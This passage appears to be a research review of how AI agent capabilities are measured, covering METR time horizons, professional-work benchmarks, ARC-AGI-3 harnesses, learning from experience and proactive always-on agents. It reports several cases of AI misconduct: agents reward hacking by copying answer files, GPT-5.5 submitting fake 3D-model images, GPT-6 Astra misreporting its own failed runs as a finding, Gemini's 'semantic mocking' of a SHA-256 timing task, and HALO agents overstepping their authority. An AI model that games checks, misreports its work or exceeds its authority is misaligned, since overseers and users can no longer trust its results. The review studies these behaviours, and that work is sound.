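| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
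| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

The real agent does worse on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict and, according to the fitted curve, better on long ones. One likely reason is that success depends heavily on the particular task as well as its length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A second attempt at a task near an agent's horizon therefore often won't help.

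The 50% figure is also of little use for jobs where failure has serious consequences. The curve for Opus 4.6 puts the chance of success at 90% for tasks of about 18 minutes and 99% for tasks of about 20 seconds.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because a horizon as short as 20 seconds is hard to measure. Measuring it properly would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If an agent with a true success rate of 99% attempts 20 easy tasks six times each, it should fail about once. If a broken scoring program marks every attempt at one task as a failure, the agent will have about seven recorded failures, and its measured success rate will be about 94%.

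The choice of curve also matters a lot. One of Barry's alternative fits gives every model the same slope, and its results imply a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes for Opus 4.6, six times as long. METR expects the true horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is slightly more than tripling each year.

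*Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to METR's test suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. The additional tasks made the time horizon estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

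The same models also had different horizons when measured on the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Growth looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

| Models released | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on Time Horizon 1.1 |
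|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with original results for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days means about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the set better overall. But the table shows that the measured rate of progress depends on which tasks are in the set and the year the trend starts, so people who quote doubling times of "seven months" and "four months" may be describing the same models.

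In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make Opus 4.6 no better than Opus 4.5, while the high end would mean it could do tasks longer than any in METR's collection.

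On 8 May METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The result is therefore best read as "16 hours or more".

### Why the tasks ran out

To confidently estimate the point on a curve where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually passes and some that it usually fails. It had plenty of both for GPT-5. For a model with a horizon of 20 hours, it had almost no tasks longer than the horizon, because no task took more than 30 hours and very few came close. The curve beyond 20 hours is mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks.

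This can have strange effects. Barry took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. The new results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve can start higher and drop more steeply.

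According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of 20 November added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and progress is still exponential. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. Faisal gives the doubling time for task length as roughly 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold growth a year.

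If a work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result is well above the 24 hours Cotra considered most likely in January and close to the top of the range she gave then. It is well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March. Comparing 40 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be a poor way to check the doubling time, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A smaller change of tasks in January raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%.

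Adding longer tasks fills the gap at the long end of the test set, but their lengths are harder to establish. Few companies would pay several engineers to spend a week each on the same test problem, and METR had timed people on only a handful of the eight-hour tasks. When Barry compared earlier estimates with measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the estimates for the new tasks are about as good, a task that METR puts at 40 hours could easily take people 10 hours or 160.

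### How much depends on the analysis

Barry tested how far the horizon of Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time of his note, would move under other reasonable choices.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
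| Private tasks, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The shared slope may well be the better method. Barry tested about a dozen methods by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curves to the rest and checking how well they predicted the missing results. The method with a single slope for all models did best. Most of the other methods also gave Opus 4.6 a shorter 50% horizon than the standard method did, and often a longer 80% horizon. By those measures, the model was less capable on long tasks than METR's headline figure indicated, but more reliable on short ones.

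About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train a model on them. Excluding these tasks made little difference for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. When METR asked Anthropic, the company said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did very well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry thinks the scores are genuine. Even so, the result shows that a handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon by several hours.

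Even a measured human time can be well off, since one person may know a trick that another has to work out. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the highest score in an exam usually owes something to luck. An agent that passes them then gets credit for longer tasks than it really did.

Nobody can remove the errors directly, so Barry added more random error to the human times, watched how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to a point with no error. This gave him an estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, but he warns against relying on the exact number. Adding as much error as the data probably already contain sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

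Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Barry concludes that reasonable alternative statistical methods nearly always give results within METR's published margins of error. Every figure in the table falls within them, though the last is only just above the lower limit of 5.3 hours. He considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistics.

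The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

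If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between models stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its stronger engineers to its harder tasks. Their times would then be too short for a typical professional, and the horizons of the best models would be too short as well. He could not test this and asked METR for the data.

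### Whether an hour is always an hour

A chart in hours suggests that equal steps on it are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October. They used the results of 26 systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared this difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

Over most of the range, the longer a task took people, the harder it was for AI, and difficulty rose steadily. But between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly constant, so a task that took people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took 3. Because a model that could do the shortest tasks in this range was already close to doing the longest, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

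Nguyen and Fithian used a curve that allows for the flat stretch, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's methods did. Some horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, mainly those of GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The criticism therefore applies to how people read the early part of the chart and barely affects the step from 5 hours to 12. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

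Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that was not expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much more able the systems have become, even where the hours on its axis are slightly wrong.

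The finding matters more for the longer tasks that METR has since added. Difficulty need not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If AI systems found tasks of 50 and 200 human hours about equally difficult, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from 50 to 200 hours, which the chart would show as two doublings. If difficulty instead rose steeply over some range, real progress would look like stagnation. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons, so that readers can see which is happening.

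METR had already conceded part of the point in March, when Barry called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. He listed estimating difficulty separately among the changes he considered reasonable but had not made. He had tried flexible curves, but they did not improve the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate curve to each system, while they fitted one shape to all systems and had much more data.

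Other researchers have applied METR's method to their own tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it on a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and finds it a useful and robust description. But the paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the puzzles and on the people whose solving times were used. The formula is a convenient fit to the results, but it doesn't explain why a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

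### Passes that don't count

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it. For example, if the scoring program compares the agent's output with a file of correct answers, an agent that finds the file can copy it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training on verifiable tasks can encourage it.

METR searches for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Some of the tasks METR rewrote or dropped for Time Horizon 1.1 had also been too easy to pass this way.

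These decisions can matter a good deal for the longest tasks. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and with six runs of each, a model's measured performance on them depends on 186 runs. If an agent passes four of its six attempts at one of these tasks and reviewers find that two of the passes were copied, its success rate on that task drops from 67% to 33%.

The corrected score counts a copied answer as a failure, which is right if the horizon is meant to measure what the agent accomplished. But an agent that took a shortcut may never have tried to solve the task honestly, so the failure does not show that it lacked the ability. For a model that cheats often, the corrected horizon could be too short as a measure of ability, and the uncorrected one is certainly too long. The corrected figure is more useful to an employer, because real problems have no answer file to copy.

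### Clean tasks and messy work

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The instructions contain everything the agent needs, nobody changes the requirements halfway through, and a program can check whether the result is right. Most paid work tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR explicitly says that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs.

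In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In its later work, their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A colleague might reject a new feature that passes every test, perhaps because it duplicates existing code or because nobody else could maintain it.

Messiness would not necessarily slow the trend. If agents could do messy tasks only a tenth as long as clean ones, and that ratio held, their horizon on messy work would be shorter but would double just as often. The trend would be misleading if the gap were widening, which could happen because developers train models so heavily on tasks that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening, although his comparison relies on horizons extrapolated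 from another index rather than METR's measurements.

The tasks in the November update were somewhat messier, and models still did worse than people on those that require judgement. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

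## Whether agents carry skill from one kind of task to another

An agent that can program alone for a week may still be unable to lay out a decent brochure. When people say an agent reasons across tasks, they may mean that it is good at many kinds of work, that it can handle a kind of work it hasn't met before, or that it does later tasks better because of earlier ones. An agent may have one of these abilities without the others. A newly hired bookkeeper may know only one kind of work but gets better at it every month, whereas a language model starts with some competence in almost every kind of work but doesn't improve with experience unless something stores what it learns.

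### Many kinds of work

METR applied its time-horizon method to fields other than software and found similar exponential growth, though the length of the horizons differed between fields. If an agent's horizon on some kind of office work were a fiftieth of its software horizon, and both doubled every four months, the office work would be nearly two years behind software.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid work agents can do from start to finish. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce what the client ordered. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation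 rate, is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the rates were 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

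The rise came partly from better models and partly from how the July tests were run. In those tests, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

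Claude Opus 4.6's results show that a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to performance on other work. On METR's tasks, it had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. It completed only 4.17% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. If its horizon had carried over, it would have completed roughly half. Part of the gap comes from the index's stricter standard, since a client can reject work that would pass an automatic test. Project length also seems to matter less in the index. Longer programming tasks are reliably harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that longer projects in the index were not.

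The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human reviewers with AI. The AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The lack of a reliable automatic check to train against may help explain why such work lags behind software.

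Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested agents on the work of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Mantell and Stewart write in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. Epoch scored the results by the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these criteria on average.

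This does not mean that Epoch could automate two-thirds of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier points. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

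In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. The test can understate progress, though, because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

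In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare an agent's output with a human expert's output for the same task, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better. The agent's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. This is useful for comparing quality, but a high score doesn't mean that an employer could leave the agent alone with the job, because an agent that wins nine comparisons can still make a disastrous mistake in the tenth.

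Researchers also disagree about which kinds of work such a test should include. GDPval includes fields based on their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake, because they expect the most expensive models to be worth their price in only a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. When it came out at the start of November, the best model scored 12%, according to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Both benchmarks cover demanding professional work, including law. The difference in scores comes from the choice of tasks and the scoring method, so neither score represents professional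 work in general.

Models' skills are uneven even across technical fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first on GDPx in late November, but Kan and colleagues still describe it as bad at software engineering.

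### Games without instructions

A model can be good at contracts, code and spreadsheets because its developer trained it on all three. To find out whether it can handle something new, a test needs tasks that resemble its training as little as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation released one in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small turn-based games, most of them unpublished. People can solve all of them, but nobody tells the player how. For a model, a game goes roughly like this:

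1. The model receives the screen as a grid in text form, along with the number of the level. It gets no rules and no goal.
2. It tries an action and receives the next screen. If a block has moved, the model may have found the piece it controls.
3. After more trials it forms a theory of what the objects do and what would complete the level.
4. It plans a series of actions, and changes the theory if a screen turns out differently from what it predicted.
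5. When it completes the level, it moves on to the next, where much of what it has found out still applies.

The score measures how efficiently the model does this. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model loses points if it needs more actions than the baseline or doesn't finish the level. A score of 100% is therefore much better than typical human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

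The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By November the best scores were at or near 100%, but they depended heavily on the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
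| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compacts the record when it gets too long.

The July figures come from OpenAI, which wanted to know why a model that solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model nearly tripled its score and produced a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied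 that it uses one setup without provider-specific features to keep the comparison between models fair.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports both scores. Its results for different levels of reasoning effort help to explain the gap between them. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted harness, which let the model keep its earlier thoughts, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. Extra effort made so little difference there that the model probably spends much of its effort in the standard harness working things out again. The adapted runs were also more than three times as fast on games solved with both harnesses.

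Almost all of the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores must therefore come from differences in keeping knowledge, since the model and the games were the same. The adapted score better measures whether the model can make sense of an unfamiliar game, because human players also remember the rules from one move to the next. The standard score is useful too, because it measures whether the model can judge which of its discoveries it will need later and write them down. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to do this without help from its provider.

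The choice of harness can even change which model comes first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, which put it about nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's best score, puts Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, slightly behind Astra's 100%.

Most models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, has 2.8% on the same list. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, has 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles with worked examples, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, being good at unfamiliar puzzles isn't enough when a model also has to find out what the puzzle is. Once leading models have understood a game, they tend to be as efficient as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to solve the games but need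 many more actions. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game in its notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote a small program to find routes through a maze, then added programs to handle combat, deal with guards on patrol, and check its predictions against the screen. It carried skill from one kind of task to another by turning an unfamiliar game into a programming problem, which it already knew how to solve.

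The games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal, which makes them unusually easy to turn into a program. Agents' skill at them may therefore not carry over to less predictable tasks, such as designing a logo for a client who changes her mind. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and that solving them does not prove general intelligence. The public games have also been available since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones. Such a model would already have practised playing games without instructions, even though the unpublished games would be new to it.

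Epoch tried another way of separating skill from familiarity. Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards, is almost ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of text about it. Its sequel came out only in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, though that setting is easier. Mantell and Stewart take this as a sign that the model does not depend only on the text it was trained on. The best human players win about 95% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, so Cotra's forecast that AI would not match them by the end of the year still held in October.

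### Getting better with practice

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned and normally stay fixed while people use it. If an agent finds on Monday that a supplier's price list is in Swiss francs, not euros, it can use this on Tuesday only if the harness has stored the fact and puts it back into the context window.

A harness can store text, code and other files. This works well for facts and procedures, but less well for judgments that are hard to put into words, such as a designer's sense that a chart is too full. Someone or something also has to decide which stored lessons apply to the current task. Developers can train their next model on records of earlier work, but this doesn't help an agent that is already in the middle of a project.

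*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stored experience helps. The researchers gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a better model. Each task began with a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve. A program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. The models were early summer's leading ones, so they do not include GPT-6 or the Fable models.

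To test learning within a task, the researchers stopped each run about halfway through and continued it in two ways. In one, the agent kept everything it had learned. In the other, a fresh agent received the half-finished solution without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. The researchers then compared the next version each agent produced.

Experience helped six of the seven models on average, over the 32 tasks that allowed the comparison. LongCat-2.0, a weaker model, gained the most, at 0.145 points, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, gained 0.036. Opus may need less help to find a good next step. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. These figures probably understate the value of experience, because the half-finished solution already contained much of what the first agent had learned.

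For learning across tasks, each model looked back at its best run on one task and wrote a short file of lessons: what had worked, what had failed and what might be useful elsewhere. It then attempted other tasks of the same general type with that file, three times each, and the researchers compared the scores with those of earlier runs without it. They did this for 19 target tasks. The changes for five of the models were:

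| Model | Change in average score | Change in best score of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

With three runs per task, the smallest of these changes could easily be chance. DeepSeek's change is harder to dismiss as chance. Its lessons were mostly about good habits, such as checking the constraints and going back to an earlier version when a change fails. Without these lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores to 0.4 would be enough to increase the average by 0.091. So DeepSeek may have gained more from avoiding scores of zero than from finding cleverer solutions.

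Specific tricks transferred less well. Opus 4.7 had learned on one task to store results for reuse, and it spent six rounds trying this on another task, where it didn't help because almost every input was different. Gemini learned to cheat, and its file of lessons recommended a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task that required a faster way to compute SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint, it calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although it had not found a faster way to compute SHA-256. If the study's average includes that result, then without it Gemini's best scores would have fallen by about 0.03 on average.

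All three models that the researchers tested this way did better with a short file of lessons than with access to everything from the earlier task. GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 also each did better with their own lessons than with the other's, even though GLM is the stronger model. A company that switches to a new model may therefore find its old agents' notes less useful than it hoped.

Li and colleagues paired tasks only within the same family, so these results are little evidence of whether lessons carry over from, say, writing fast code to training models. A smaller experiment in the same study did test transfer between families. Claude Opus 4.8 watched LongCat-2.0 work on three tasks that involved making systems faster, and revised LongCat-2.0's harness over four rounds. The new harness included instructions to find out what the scoring program rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls,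 and protect the best version so far. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type, and GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated types of task, although the instructions seem general enough to apply to almost any task.

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) tested the effect of practice more directly, by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours, and people may need dozens of plays to master the game. The study found little evidence that models learned from experience. Their scores stayed roughly flat over 30 plays and were far below those of expert humans.

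Scores have risen a great deal since then. Epoch AI says that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have played better than the median human on average and occasionally as well as top players. But a model can play well from the start without learning anything between plays. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch now bans. Astra learned from experience if it discovered the card's strength in one play and remembered it for the next, but not if it recognized that strength as soon as it read the card.

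## Whether agents take initiative

In all the tests described so far, people chose the task and told the agent when to start. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats who first decides what should be done as a more basic question than how well an agent does it.

Agents can take more or less initiative. The mildest form is starting a task on a trigger, such as a scheduled time. For example, an agent with access to a family's email and calendar might go through the coming week every Friday at five and send the parents a list of appointments. Nobody asks for the list each Friday, but somebody set up the schedule and wrote the instruction.

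An agent shows more initiative when it adds its own steps toward a goal the user set. For example, a mother might ask an agent to book a restaurant for her son's birthday. While looking for the guest list, the agent finds an old email about a nut allergy, so it asks the restaurant what it can serve without nuts.

The strongest form of initiative is choosing the goal. For example, an agent might conclude from the bills in a family's inbox that they pay too much for heating and start negotiating with other suppliers, although nobody had mentioned heating or asked it to save money.

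How much initiative an action shows depends partly on how the original instruction was worded. If an agent is scheduled to run on Fridays and told to "see whether anything needs doing", it has to decide what needs doing, so it will add steps that nobody specified. If it is told to "make our lives easier", even adjusting the heating might fall within the request. A goal that an agent seems to have chosen may therefore be its interpretation of a very broad request.

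### How always-on agents work

An always-on agent is an ordinary agent on a computer that stays on, with access to the user's accounts and something that starts it when nobody is typing. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps, uses a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the set-up process creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes:

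1. When the 30 minutes are up, the harness waits until the agent has finished any other work.
2. It sends the model a standing instruction, the main conversation and any checklist stored with the job. The checklist might tell the model to look for work that has become blocked.
3. The model looks around with its tools. If it finds something, it writes a message, which the harness sends to the owner. If not, it returns a fixed code and the harness sends nothing.
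4. The model can change the checklist for the next check.

The owner can limit the checks to certain hours, rewrite the instruction or delete the job. These settings determine when the agent runs and whom it may write to, but the model decides what deserves a message.

OpenClaw used to have a separate "heartbeat" function for this. It has since made the heartbeat an ordinary scheduled job, like a weekly report. The change also removed a filter that blocked duplicate messages, so an agent may now tell its owner the same thing several times.

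Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also has a heartbeat. In the example in the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the user tells the agent to check newly installed software every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. Whenever the time is up and the session is idle, the harness inserts this instruction into the conversation as a normal user message, as if the user had typed it again.

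Both agents start work when triggered. The instruction for OpenClaw's default check is open enough that the agent can add steps. Neither agent is designed to choose its own goals, though an OpenClaw agent that edits its checklist has some influence over what it works on next.

### Measuring good and bad initiative

An agent that offers help unasked may miss something the user would have wanted to know, or it may interrupt, assume too much or overstep. A test that counted only useful offers would reward an agent for offering help constantly, because unwanted offers would not lower its score.

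The most detailed test so far is *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from October. It includes 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet and private files, and 400 scenarios in which a need or opportunity gradually emerges but nobody asks for help. A future activity may lack something it needs, work may be stuck, something may be about to go wrong, or an optional benefit may be available.

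At various points the agent sees what has happened so far. It can look things up before deciding whether to do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or carry out an action. Suppose the calendar shows a trip, and the agent looks up a database that shows the traveller lacks some supplies and a file that shows she has not authorised any purchases. It should remind her about the supplies but not buy them.

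Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, 800 from each. They accepted a response if it was useful, well timed and within the agent's authority, and they accepted silence if there was no good reason to act yet. The published figures let readers split each model's score into accepted silence and accepted action.

| Model | Accepted silence | Accepted action | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
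| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.8% | 50.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 44.8% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.8% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% |

Grok took more acceptable actions than either of the models ranked above it, but it almost never refrained from acting. When Opus and Grok acted, they were right about equally often (66% and 65%). Opus ranked higher because it more often left people alone when it should have.

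The models failed by doing too much far more often than by doing too little. Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. The models wrongly did nothing in less than 3% of all responses. Qwen3.8-27B never made that mistake, but only because it stayed silent in just 3 of its 800 responses. The annotators rejected 45% of its responses.

The best model also looked things up most, with about four rounds of lookups per response, compared with an average of 1.2 for the open-source models. Reminders that drew on the contents of local files were more often acceptable. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that an agent needs more information to tell whether the user has already dealt with something.

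If an OpenClaw agent made mistakes as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in this test, its 48 checks a day would produce about 13 bad decisions. The real number is probably much lower, because something is always happening in HALO's scenarios, while nothing comes up in most half-hours of most people's lives. But the test also understates the harm of repeated mistakes. It resets the situation after each decision, so a fifth needless reminder counts no more than the first. Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators were judging on behalf of fictional users.

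*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to simulate a user. The assistant watches what the user does and may propose a task. The benchmark records how often the assistant makes a proposal, how often the user accepts, and how often the assistant then completes the task. Fewer proposals count as better, and an assistant that makes many proposals but has few accepted is too eager. The paper tests seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

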